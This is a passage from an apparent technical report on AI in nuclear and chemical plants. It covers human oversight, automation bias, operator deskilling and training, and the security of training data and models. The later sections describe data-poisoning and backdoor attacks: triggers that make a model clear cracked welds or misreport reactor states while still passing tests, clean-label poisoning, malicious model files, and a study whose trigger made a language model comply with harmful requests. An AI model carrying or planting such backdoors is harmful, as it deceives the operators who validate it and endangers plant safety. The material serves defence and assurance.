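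Operators often have nothing against which to check a trained model's output. For example, no second instrument measures whether a weld is sound, and nobody can memorise how the model reaches its answer. Operators may notice a stuck gauge because it stops moving, but a wrong "no defect" result looks the same as a correct one. People also tend to give a language model's fluent, confident text more authority than it deserves. Adelard warns that users may also believe the program understands the plant when it does not.

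### Too much trust and too little

Excessive trust often starts with good experience. For example, an engineer may find over two years that a model's advice on servicing pumps is always right, and stop comparing it with the vibration readings. If the plant then begins to draw grittier water, the bearings wear faster than the model predicts. The engineer's trust was reasonable at first, but the conditions that justified it have changed. Adelard adds that users may also trust an AI too much because they judge it by its success on easy cases, or defer to it because they doubt their own ability to do a complex task.

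False alarms reduce operators' trust. If a monitor gives 40 warnings a month, of which two are real, and each takes half an hour to check, staff spend 19 hours a month on false alarms. They may start to postpone the checks, which also delays their response to the real warnings. A few early mistakes on tasks that look simple can also damage trust. Staff who see a waste-sorting model confuse a glove with a metal tool may ignore it even on items that it recognises better than they do.

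People may also distrust an AI system because it does something right in an unfamiliar way, as when the operators in Yokkaichi asked to stop the AI. A supervisor cannot easily tell a surprising but good plan from a failure. Operators therefore need information that helps them tell the two apart, because encouraging them to trust AI more, or less, will not help in every case.

### Three forms of human oversight

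Adelard describes three arrangements, which differ in when the person acts.

| Arrangement | Role of the person | Plant example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-command | Requests each task, and the AI does only that task | Engineer asks a program to find past reports about a valve |
| Human-in-the-loop | Approves all decisions, or the key ones, before they take effect | Engineer approves a proposed maintenance date |
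| Human-on-the-loop | Watches the AI act and intervenes when necessary | Operator supervises the AI that controls a distillation column |

An expert group advising the European Commission used the terms in 2019, before the EU legislation to which Adelard attributes them, and with somewhat different definitions. A safety case should therefore state what the person does instead of relying on the label. Adelard considers human-in-the-loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses. It suggests human-in-command for more critical uses or while an AI system is new.

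To deal with an error, people have to sense that something may be wrong, confirm it, tell someone who can act, prevent harm, find the cause and correct the system. When time is short, preventing harm has to come before finding the cause.

If an AI controller supplies too little cooling to the chemical vessel, and the vessel is at 70 °C and warming by 2 °C a minute, the operator has ten minutes before the trip acts at 90 °C.

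| Step | Minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the rising temperature | 4 | 4 |
| Check a second sensor and the cooling flow | 2 | 6 |
| Ask the shift manager for permission to intervene | 3 | 9 |
| Take manual control and open the valve | 1 | 10 |
| Wait for the cooling to take effect | 1 | 11 |

The operator does everything correctly but finishes a minute too late to prevent the trip. With authority to act alone, the operator would finish in eight minutes. An alarm for low cooling flow could also shorten the first step. Without such changes, the safety case should not count this operator as a barrier against the trip.

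### Experiments with AI aids

Few published experiments have tested licensed plant operators with modern AI, so much of the useful evidence comes from medicine and from simulations with other participants. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports the experiment closest to a control room setting. In a process control simulation, 24 participants used an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. The researchers recorded how much information each participant looked up to verify the aid's diagnoses. Participants generally checked too little, and those who followed a wrong recommendation checked especially poorly.

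Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flying task. Some had an aid that announced most events but missed a few. Students with the aid responded to 59 per cent of the events it missed, while students without an aid responded to 97 per cent of the same events. Some of those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions, even though instruments they knew to be correct contradicted it.

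Professionals are vulnerable to automation bias too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
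|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Reading weld radiographs is a similar task, so a plant should expect a similar effect, though not necessarily of the same size. A useful weld model would make far fewer errors than this fake system did, so radiographers would have less reason to become suspicious of it.

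### Whether explanations help

An explanation might help a user see that an AI's answer is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 clinicians, who diagnosed patients with breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. In some cases they also saw an AI prediction, either alone or with a map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. Some of the predictions came from a deliberately biased model.

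| Help given | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Normal AI | +2.9 percentage points |
| Normal AI with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and even that could be due to chance. A similar map might help with some weld errors. If it highlights a scratch, the radiographer can see that the model was wrong to call it a pore. But if the model has overlooked a pore, the map may not draw attention to it.

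According to Adelard, an explanation is appropriate only if it is correct and the operator can understand it, and current methods for explaining complex models do not achieve this. It may be more useful to give operators information that could show the AI is wrong, such as the original readings, a log of recent changes and the data behind an answer. They also need a way to correct the output or return to an earlier, trusted state.

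The order in which people see information also matters. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, reports an experiment with 199 participants who used AI advice. Designs that made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's answer, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked these designs least. In a weld inspection, the radiographer could record a verdict before the model's marks appear. This takes longer, so it is better kept for critical welds.

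### Does a human check make AI safe?

A person who checks an AI system's output needs enough time, the knowledge to judge the output, information that does not come from the AI, and attention at the right moment. Any of these can be missing, although people who defend an AI system often cite human checking.

Checking an AI program's output takes time, which is often what the plant hoped to save. If a program grades 60 condition reports an hour and one engineer has to approve them all, the engineer has one minute for each. Reading a two-page report and looking up the equipment's history takes longer than that, so the engineer can properly check only some of them.

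**Operators' knowledge** presents a similar conflict. Adelard expects operators to be able, in a sense, to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. But it also notes that plants may use AI so that they can employ less skilled, cheaper operators. A plant that does this saves money by weakening the check on which its safety case may depend. The three regulators suggest keeping a minimum qualification level for jobs that AI supports.

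A radiographer can check the AI's result against independent information by looking at the film. An engineer who receives an AI summary of 200 documents will find this much harder, because checking the summary properly means reading the documents. An operator may compare the AI's advice with a temperature display without realising that both use the same faulty sensor.

**Attention** suffers when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to find tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did.

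If people who check AI output also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, cutting the AI's error rate tenfold would cut the combined system's error rate by less than that. If the AI errs in 10 per cent of cases and checkers miss 16 per cent of those errors, 1.6 per cent of cases end in an error. If the AI errs in 1 per cent of cases and checkers miss 30 per cent of those errors, the figure is 0.3 per cent, about a fivefold reduction.

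The person catches an AI error only when all four conditions are met. If each is met 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the person catches 0.9⁴ ≈ 66 per cent of the AI's errors. To catch 90 per cent, each condition would have to be met about 97 per cent of the time.

A human check can therefore reduce risk without making an unsafe AI system safe. Catching two-thirds of the errors would still be valuable, especially as a person may notice kinds of error that no monitor was designed to detect. But the dutyholder needs evidence for the catch rate it claims. It can get this by planting known errors, such as films with real defects that the system shows as cleared, before any weld goes into service. If radiographers catch 29 out of 29 independent planted errors, the dutyholder can say with 95 per cent confidence that they catch more than 90 per cent of such errors. The planted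 errors must resemble real ones, and the staff must not be able to tell when they are being tested.

### Losing the skill to do without AI

A fallback to manual control works only while operators can still run the plant themselves. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from several other countries, warns that over-reliance on AI can erode skills until staff can no longer manage the plant when the AI fails.

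The most direct measurement of deskilling comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after it (145 of 648).

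The study did not prove that AI caused the decline. The researchers counted 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, against 795 in the earlier one, so a heavier workload may explain the decline. Differences between the patients may also explain part of it. For plants, the result is most relevant to people who search images for defects, such as weld radiographers, because they use a similar skill, and less relevant to operators who control equipment.

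Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' skills in scanning instruments and handling the controls were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If plant operators are similar, they may remember how to open a valve by hand but become slower to work out which valve to open.

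Regular testing gives some nuclear operators, such as American licence holders, who must pass an operating test every year, some protection against losing their skills. Inspectors and maintenance engineers are seldom tested as often. A plant can preserve skills by running without the AI at regular intervals. On a distillation column like the one in Yokkaichi, manual control for one shift in 20 would give up about 5 per cent of the steam saving, but it would also show whether the operators could still take over.

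### What training should include

The joint paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC says that a plant should develop a training programme whenever it introduces a new system, including AI. Like the rest of the paper, this is a principle and not a requirement. The regulators suggest teaching people how the AI works, how to identify its failures, how to intervene and how to bring it back into service. Training for the vessel's AI controller could cover these topics.

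| Subject | Exercise |
|---|---|
| Limits of the AI | Decide which of 20 situations lie outside the conditions in which the AI was tested |
| Bad output | Find the error when the AI responds to a faulty flow reading |
| Taking over | Restore cooling by hand after the AI leaves the valve too far closed |
| Handing back | Decide whether the AI may resume control, and carry out the transfer |
| Work without AI | Run a complete batch manually |

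Telling people that the AI can fail may not be enough to make them check its advice. In the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though not completely. Trainers should therefore have the AI give some plausible wrong answers during training, including some that contradict only one instrument.

Operators need to take as much care when returning control to the AI as when taking over from it. If an operator has opened the cooling valve to 80 per cent and switches the AI back on while its setting is still 40 per cent, the valve could suddenly move to 40 per cent. Before the transfer, the operator should know why the AI failed, check that the vessel is back within the AI's operating conditions, and compare the two settings. The control system can help by moving the valve gradually from one setting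 to the other.

An update can make good training obsolete. An operator may have learned that the AI is poor at handling cold feed but good during a fast start-up. If retraining the AI reverses this, the operator will check the wrong cases. The regulators want training programmes that the plant can adapt as the AI changes. After an update, operators could repeat the training exercises with the new version and receive a short list of situations in which it behaves differently.

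Adelard lists further competences for users, including understanding data and recognising ambiguous language and ethical problems. It says researchers still need to define these competences more exactly. Knowledge of the plant should come first, because a user who understands neural networks but not the vessel cannot tell whether a cooling rate is dangerous.

Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that the companies Nuclearn and GSE Solutions are adding AI to nuclear simulators for operator training and analysis. If the AI helps assess trainees, instructors will have to check its judgements, or its mistakes could affect how a whole group of operators works.

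### Judging suppliers and assigning responsibility

British nuclear regulators expect a dutyholder to be an "intelligent customer", with its own staff knowing enough to specify what they buy, supervise the supplier and judge the result. For AI, staff need to understand both the hazard and the test evidence. If a supplier says its pump model has never missed a failure, staff should ask how many failures it was tested on, because a perfect record on only three means little. They should also ask who chose those failures and whether the version tested is the one for sale.

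A small chemical company may not be able to employ machine learning specialists. It could hire an independent assessor or share one with other companies, but it still needs someone who can explain which errors would be dangerous at its own plant. Without that explanation, the assessor may address the wrong question and produce findings that are correct but useless to the company.

Regulators need similar expertise. ONR and the NRC have used contractors to study AI, and ONR also brought outside specialists into its sandbox. This is sensible while the field is changing quickly, but the companies they regulate may also need the same specialists. Inspectors therefore need enough knowledge to question their own advisers as well as the dutyholder.

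Adelard warns against using people as a "liability sink", which means having someone oversee an AI mainly so that they take responsibility for errors they had no real chance of catching. It distinguishes role, moral, legal and causal responsibility. Suppose an engineer approves an AI's bad advice after a one-minute check, and a pump fails. The engineer's role included checking the advice, and the model's error helped cause the failure. The manager who allowed only a minute for the check may bear much of the moral responsibility. Legal responsibility for the plant's safety stays with the dutyholder, whatever its contract with the supplier says.

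Blame also affects safety directly. Adelard wants operators to challenge the AI whenever they are uneasy, even if an investigation later finds nothing wrong. Few will do so if every needless stop counts against them. The three regulators ask how a plant will apply what it learns about its safety culture to the system. The plant might change the model or return a task to people.

### NIVA, an assistant for American nuclear plants

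Language-model assistants are a difficult case for all these ideas, because they can answer almost any question and their users often can't easily check the answer. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) for the whole American reactor fleet. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes a shortage of engineers as part of the background. The shortage makes the tool more useful, but it also leaves fewer experienced people to notice its mistakes.

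NIVA started with two assistants, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). The Knowledge Assistant draws on regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer questions. The Operating Experience Assistant searches records of past events by meaning as well as by keyword, so a search for a "stuck" valve might return a report of a valve that "failed to move". Users can then ask questions about the results.

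Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, shows that NIVA uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program selects passages that seem relevant to the question and a language model then writes an answer from them. Nuclear Engineering International reports that NIVA's answers include citations, so users can look up the original records.

NIVA does not control equipment. IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot, wrote that "so far" the assistants report to people and stay away from plant operations. This describes current practice, not a legal ban. The next planned module, the Troubleshooting Assistant, would give advice as well as information. It is meant to suggest which part of a system may have failed and take staff through the problem step by step. Austin's schedule from March 2026 placed the module in the second quarter of the year, but at the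 launch in August, Atomic Canyon was still planning to begin a pilot later in the year.

There is little public evidence on NIVA's accuracy. Three industry organisations helped to develop and validate it, and plants tried it for six months, but the public accounts of this work include no error rate. The organisations are the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association; the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies; and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets standards for plants. All three know the industry's documents well, so they are suitable judges of NIVA's answers. However, INPO sponsored the project and EPRI managed it, so their validation is not independent.

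Nuclear Engineering International says that field testing at the Diablo Canyon plant proved that the AI could work without dangerous errors. It does not say how many answers were checked or what counted as dangerous, and the tests involved an earlier product. Even a good result on a few hundred answers would not rule out many dangerous errors across the fleet. If 50 plants each asked 100 questions a day and one answer in 1,000 was dangerously wrong, the AI would give an average of five dangerously wrong answers a day.

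Citations help engineers catch wrong statements but are much less useful for catching omissions. For example, an engineer might ask about past failures of a certain valve when the archive holds ten relevant reports. If the assistant finds eight and summarises them correctly, the engineer can open all eight citations and confirm that each supports the answer. Nothing on the screen shows that two reports are missing, and one of them may be the only record of the valve sticking in cold weather. The search may have missed that report because it is older and uses another name for the valve. The language model can also leave out a warning from a passage that the search did find.

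To measure omissions, experts would have to collect all the reports relevant to a set of questions before anyone asked the assistant those questions. They could then count how many of the reports it found. Reports that would change a safety decision should have their own score, because missing one of them matters more than missing ten routine ones.

The assistant also has to be compared with the way engineers searched before. Suppose the assistant finds 80 per cent of the relevant reports and a single keyword search finds half. If engineers used to try three different keyword searches, and these missed reports independently, they found 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 per cent. An engineer who now stops after one convincing answer from the assistant finds fewer reports than before, even though the assistant is better than any single keyword search. Adding one keyword search would raise the share to 1 − 0.2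 × 0.5 = 90 per cent, again assuming independent misses, so a plant could require one whenever the answer will affect a safety decision.

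## Protecting training data and models before installation

The AI errors described so far, such as a weld model missing a pore, are accidents. Safety, in the narrow sense, is protection against unintended harm, while security is protection against deliberate harm. *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain* (Case Lackner and Zarka, 2025) adopts the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition of nuclear security, which centres on "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts". An accident and an attack can both lead to the same leaking weld, but the evidence differs because an attacker can choose a fault that the tests will not find.

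Data poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The aim is often a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A weld-inspection model with a backdoor might find defects as well as any other model but clear every film that carries a certain faint mark.

### Why tests can miss a planted fault

Suppose the mark appears by chance on one film in a million. A test on 2,995 random films has only a 0.3 per cent chance of including a marked film. If the model passes, the developers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it errs on fewer than one ordinary film in 1,000. But an attacker who can put the mark on the film of a cracked weld can make the model fail on that film almost every time. The test result assumes that marked films are as rare in use as they were in the test, and an attacker can make them more common.

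A larger test hardly helps. With 29,956 films, the chance that the test includes the mark rises to about 3 per cent, and the tester would still have to notice that this one error was not a random mistake. Testers also cannot try every possible trigger, because a trigger can be any pattern in the image.

Chae, Kim and Koo (2024), in *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks in AI-Based Nuclear Power Plant Operator Support System*, make the same point from the attacker's side. To be effective, a poisoned model must pass verification and validation in the supply chain, so the attacker needs it to perform well on clean data. They describe backdoor tests on a Korean model that diagnoses reactor faults, but give no results.

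### Where someone could tamper with a model

If someone alters a plant's stored vibration readings from before past pump failures, a model trained on them may learn that a failing bearing is normal. VCDNP's *Data Security* (2026), from a Vienna research centre on nuclear security, warns that connected sensors give attackers more ways into a plant's systems, and asks whether better maintenance forecasts are worth that risk. An employee of a labelling contractor could also falsify the labels, marking weld films that show lack of fusion as "no defect" without altering the images.

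Developers who have too few films of their own may add public datasets, to which strangers can contribute. They may also start from a pre-trained model, which retains whatever its earlier developers trained into it. According to *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring risks to machine learning models, an attacker can also tamper with a finished model without touching its training data, by changing the model's values or structure or by replacing the whole model with another.

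A model file can be dangerous to open. Some common formats store the model's values along with instructions for rebuilding it, and the computer follows these instructions when it opens the file. A malicious file can therefore run any program its author chooses before the model is used. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models with harmful code on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. One of them gave a remote computer control of the machine that loaded it, although its author may have been a researcher testing the site's defences. A year later, another company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models there that the site's scanner had not flagged. Neither case involved an industrial plant, but an engineer who tries a downloaded model on a work laptop takes the same risk.

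Models also need software libraries to run. For five days in December 2022, people who installed a preliminary version of PyTorch, one of the most widely used machine learning libraries, could receive a malicious package in place of one of its components. The package collected files from their computers. Adelard expects that the ready-made products plants buy will increasingly contain code written by language models, so buyers will have another source of code to ask about.

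Finally, an update can introduce any of these problems after the original model has passed its checks. Staff may also examine an update less carefully because they already trust the supplier.

### Experiments on reactor and power-grid models

There is no public evidence that anyone has poisoned a fault-detection model in a working plant, but researchers have poisoned models trained on simulated data. The Idaho National Laboratory report *Complete Evaluation on Advanced Reactor Machine Learning Subversion Attacks* (Spirito, Kerby and colleagues, 2023) describes backdoors planted in models that classify a reactor's state from its readings. In one experiment, the trigger was meant to make the model report that a feedwater pump had stopped.

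| Stage | Correct on ordinary data | Triggered data classified as a pump trip |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 79.1% | 3.6% |
| After the attack | 82.8% | 98.4% |
| After retraining on clean data | 79.7% | 6.4% |

The poisoned model did better on ordinary data than the original, probably because the attack involved extra training. A buyer who compared the two on a normal test would have chosen the poisoned one. A false report of a pump trip could lead operators to shut down a healthy reactor, but mistaking a fault for normal operation is more dangerous. An experiment with data from another reactor simulator used a trigger meant to cause that error. The share of triggered data that the model classified as normal rose from 51 to 100 per cent, while its accuracy on ordinary data stayed at 99 per cent.

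Backdoors sometimes reduce a model's ordinary accuracy. *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022) reports on attacks against three types of model that locate faults in a simulated power grid. With a tenth of the training data poisoned, more than 98 per cent of the attacks succeeded on each type. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.04 percentage points for one type, 1.8 for another and 9.3 for the third. The test set had about 328 samples, so one extra error would lower accuracy by about 0.3 points. Nobody could have noticed the smallest drop, but a drop of 9.3 points should lead any buyer to question the model.

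In these two studies, the attackers had far more access than an outsider normally would. A tenth of the grid model's training data was about 131 samples, and the Idaho team retrained the models itself. The experiments are good evidence that a backdoor can survive a normal test, but they reveal little about how easily someone could plant one in a real project.

Checking labels would not catch every attack of this kind. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) poisoned a grid model using only correctly labelled samples. They slightly altered samples of normal operation so that the model learned to treat the alteration itself as a sign of normal operation. An expert reviewing those samples would have agreed with every label. The model's ordinary accuracy fell from 87 to 84 per cent.

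### Poisoning that a clean test can find

Some poisoning has no trigger and simply makes the model worse. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 anomaly detectors trained on data from a water treatment test plant. The detectors were supposed to learn from normal operation only, but the researchers added records of attacks on the plant to the training data as if they were normal. Attack records could also get in by accident, for instance when someone exports the wrong hours from the plant's archive.

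They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect detector scores 1. The weld model from the earlier example, with 90 per cent recall and 15 per cent precision, scores only 0.26.

With clean training data, the five best detectors scored between 0.85 and 0.88. After the researchers added one randomly chosen attack record for every 100 normal ones, four of the five fell to between about 0.3 and 0.44. Three of these four compare each reading with similar examples from training, so once those examples include a few attack records, a new attack of the same kind has close neighbours that count as normal.

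Four simpler detectors hardly changed, losing at most 0.07 in any test. They summarise the data as a whole, so a few bad records have little influence. But they performed worse with clean training data. One, based on principal component analysis, missed 31 per cent of attack records, while the best of the fragile detectors missed 14 per cent. An operator that can vouch for its data might reasonably prefer the fragile detector.

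The size of the effect may differ at other plants. For most detectors, the researchers split the records at random, so an attack record in the training data could come from moments before or after one in the test data. Poisoning with records of quite different attacks would probably do less damage.

Testing on data free of tampering exposed the damage here because the damage did not depend on a trigger. If an operator draws the training and test data from the same corrupted archive, both will contain attack records labelled as normal, and a detector that ignores attacks will appear to be correct.

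### The 2025 study of language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that poisoning gets harder as models grow, because a larger model learns from more data and the bad examples make up a smaller share of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

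The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion adjustable values, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

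The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

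The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In this experiment, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. This experiment is closer to what a plant might do, since an operator that adapts a language model to its own documents is fine-tuning it.

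The study tested a simple and conspicuous behaviour, producing gibberish, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study also did not test whether backdoors planted in the initial training survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. One backdoor gradually weakened when training continued on clean text.

The figure of 250 poisoned documents is of little use for judging the risk to a small industrial model. If a weld model learns from 2,000 films, 250 of them are an eighth of the data, and nobody has shown that a fixed number of poisoned films works across weld models of different sizes. A small dataset is also easier to check. If someone has mislabelled 40 of the 2,000 films and a second expert checks a random 200, the chance that the expert sees none of the 40 is only about 1.5 per cent. If 250 poisoned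 documents are hidden among 100 million, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has a 97.5 per cent chance of seeing none.

The study matters more for assistants built on large language models. A supplier cannot dismiss the risk of poisoning just because poisoned documents would be a tiny fraction of the training data.

### Provenance, hashes and signatures

The main official advice on these risks is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency released on 22 May 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) lists its partners as the US agencies CISA and the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The text on the FBI's complaint website covers three sources of risk in detail: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift. The advice is for all industries, and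 plants are not required to follow it.

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data, code or a model came from and who changed it. For a weld film, the record might name the weld, the date, the radiographer, the scanner and everyone who set or changed the label. If the operator later learns that one labeller was dishonest, it can find the films that person labelled, remove them and retrain the model. Without the record, it might have to discard the whole collection. However, the record can't show whether a label is correct.

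The guidance recommends using authoritative sources, keeping a signed provenance database and checking data with cryptographic hashes, according to a summary in Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. If one pixel of one film changes, the hash of the collection changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A matching hash therefore means that the file has not changed since someone first calculated the hash. It does not protect against an attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash.

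A digital signature closes that gap. The supplier signs the file's hash with a secret key, and the dutyholder checks the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature means that someone with the secret key approved exactly this file. The signature is still valid if the supplier signed an already poisoned model or if a thief used the key. The guidance also calls for signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge, which is sensible because plants may have to rely on their records for decades.

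The best time to calculate the first hash is when the scanner or sensor produces the data. If the operator waits until it sends the data to the developer, the hash will not reveal any earlier tampering. Even when data is hashed at the source, false readings from a faulty or manipulated sensor will still have valid signatures.

### Safe files, scans and inventories

The dutyholder can refuse model files that can run code. Formats such as safetensors store only the model's values and a short description of them, not code. Using them removes almost all the danger of the malicious files on Hugging Face, with little effort. Engineers still have to check the separate program that uses the values, and a safe format does not remove a backdoor in the values themselves.

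If a supplier insists on a riskier format, a scanner can search the file for suspicious instructions. Scanners are good at finding known tricks, but the two models that ReversingLabs found show that a clean scan is weak evidence that a file is safe. It is safer to open an unfamiliar file for the first time on a computer isolated from the plant's networks.

Scanning the values themselves for a backdoor is much harder. Spirito and colleagues found that poisoned models often had a wider spread of values in their last layer, and used this to distinguish them from clean ones with 84 to 100 per cent accuracy. They considered the perfect scores strange, and had tested only one type of network. Even a good scanner would mostly raise false alarms if backdoors are rare. If it is right 95 per cent of the time for both clean and poisoned models, and one delivered model in 1,000 is poisoned, only about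 one in 50 flagged models would have a backdoor. A flagged model deserves a closer look, but a dutyholder could not reject a supplier on the scan result alone.

A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the parts of a product and their versions. When someone discovers a malicious library, the dutyholder can look up within minutes whether any of its systems contain it. Under the plant guidance by CISA and its partners, operators should require such a list from suppliers and ask where the AI models in a product come from. The basic entries are the same for AI as for other software, but for a trained model the dutyholder would also want the list to include the datasets and any earlier model it was built on, because these determine its behaviour. An inventory does not show whether the listed parts are sound, and it is only as complete as the supplier makes it.

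### Test data, retraining and configuration control

Someone other than the developers should hold the final test data. As noted earlier, developers who know the test may fit the model to it. Separate custody also improves security, because an attacker with access to both the training and test data can alter them so that they agree. If the plant's inspection department keeps its own films, collected and labelled separately, the attacker has to corrupt two collections instead of one. The separate test then exposes damage like that in the water plant experiment, but it is still unlikely to expose a backdoor.

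Retraining on trusted data can weaken a backdoor that nobody has found. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) reports that retraining on small amounts of clean data significantly reduced the backdoor's effect across a range of models, without knowledge of how the attacker had poisoned them. Retraining also undid nearly all of the attack in the Idaho experiment with the pump trip. In another of the team's tests, one result after retraining matched its value before the attack to four decimal places, and the team wanted to check that.

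The operator does not know the trigger, so it cannot confirm that retraining has removed a backdoor. Retraining is still a reasonable precaution for a model from outside, provided the operator does it before the final test and does not claim in the safety case that every backdoor has been removed.

Configuration control means recording exactly what is installed and letting only authorised people change it. Before starting the system, staff compare the hash of the installed model with the hash of the tested one. They must also check the settings, the libraries and the program that prepares the images, so these belong in the same controlled package as the model. For example, if the weld model flags films that score above 0.5 and someone raises this threshold to 0.99, the system will miss many defects even though the model is unchanged. A second person should approve each change so that a dishonest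 employee cannot make one alone.

With these controls in place, the dutyholder can be confident that the installed system is the one that was tested, and that known people produced it from known data. Some of those people may still have been dishonest or careless, so the dutyholder also has to assess the suppliers.

### Suppliers and their secrets

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises organisations to identify every supplier, manufacturer, distributor, retailer and subcontractor behind an AI system and ask about their security controls. Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) calls this approach "Know Your Supplier" and adds that organisations should work out where existing cybersecurity practice falls short for AI data. In the weld project, an ordinary supplier check might cover the company that sells the software but overlook the freelance radiographers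 who labelled the films.

Documents from suppliers need checking too. Case Lackner and Zarka warn that AI can help criminals forge certificates, so the dutyholder should confirm a certificate with the body named on it, using contact details from another source.

Suppliers often regard their training data and methods as trade secrets, and a competitor could indeed use the data to copy the model. Secrecy can also improve security, because some attacks are much easier for someone who knows the model and its data. Spirito and colleagues advise developers to treat training data as highly sensitive for this reason. But the dutyholder has to justify the system to a regulator, and needs evidence of its security that others can examine, not just the supplier's assurance.

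The supplier and dutyholder can often settle this without full disclosure. An independent assessor can examine the data at the supplier's office under a confidentiality agreement and report whether the provenance records are complete. The supplier can also give the dutyholder a hash of the training data when it delivers the model, and promise to keep the data. The hash reveals almost nothing about the films, but after an incident an investigator can use it to check that the supplier has handed over the original data and not an edited version. The dutyholder can also run its own tests without knowing how the model was trained.

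The contract should also cover the period after purchase. CISA and its partners want suppliers to tell customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, even without a conventional software flaw. They also want the operator to be able to switch AI features off.

The plant's own data also needs protection, because a supplier may want to train on it and it can include network diagrams and safety logic that would be useful to an attacker. The same agencies advise operators to state in a data usage policy what the supplier may do with this data and where the supplier may store it.

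A supplier that built its product on a downloaded model may have no record of the original training data, and no contract can make it provide evidence it never had. The dutyholder then has to assume the model might do anything and rely on barriers that do not depend on it.

### Building a model or adapting one

An operator can buy a finished system, develop its own or have a supplier customise an existing one. For a weld model, the choice is often between training a bespoke model from scratch on radiographs and fine-tuning a general image model.

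Fine-tuning needs fewer radiographs, because the general model has already learned to recognise edges and textures from millions of ordinary photographs. This makes it very attractive where defects are scarce. However, the provenance record covers only the last part of the training, so the dutyholder may be able to account for all 2,000 radiographs but none of the photographs.

Publishing a model's weights does not solve this problem. Case Lackner and Zarka point out that open-weight models let users adapt them but give little insight into how they work. Many people have examined a popular open model, so someone may have noticed a crude fault. But it is also a more rewarding target, since one successful attack reaches every product built on it.

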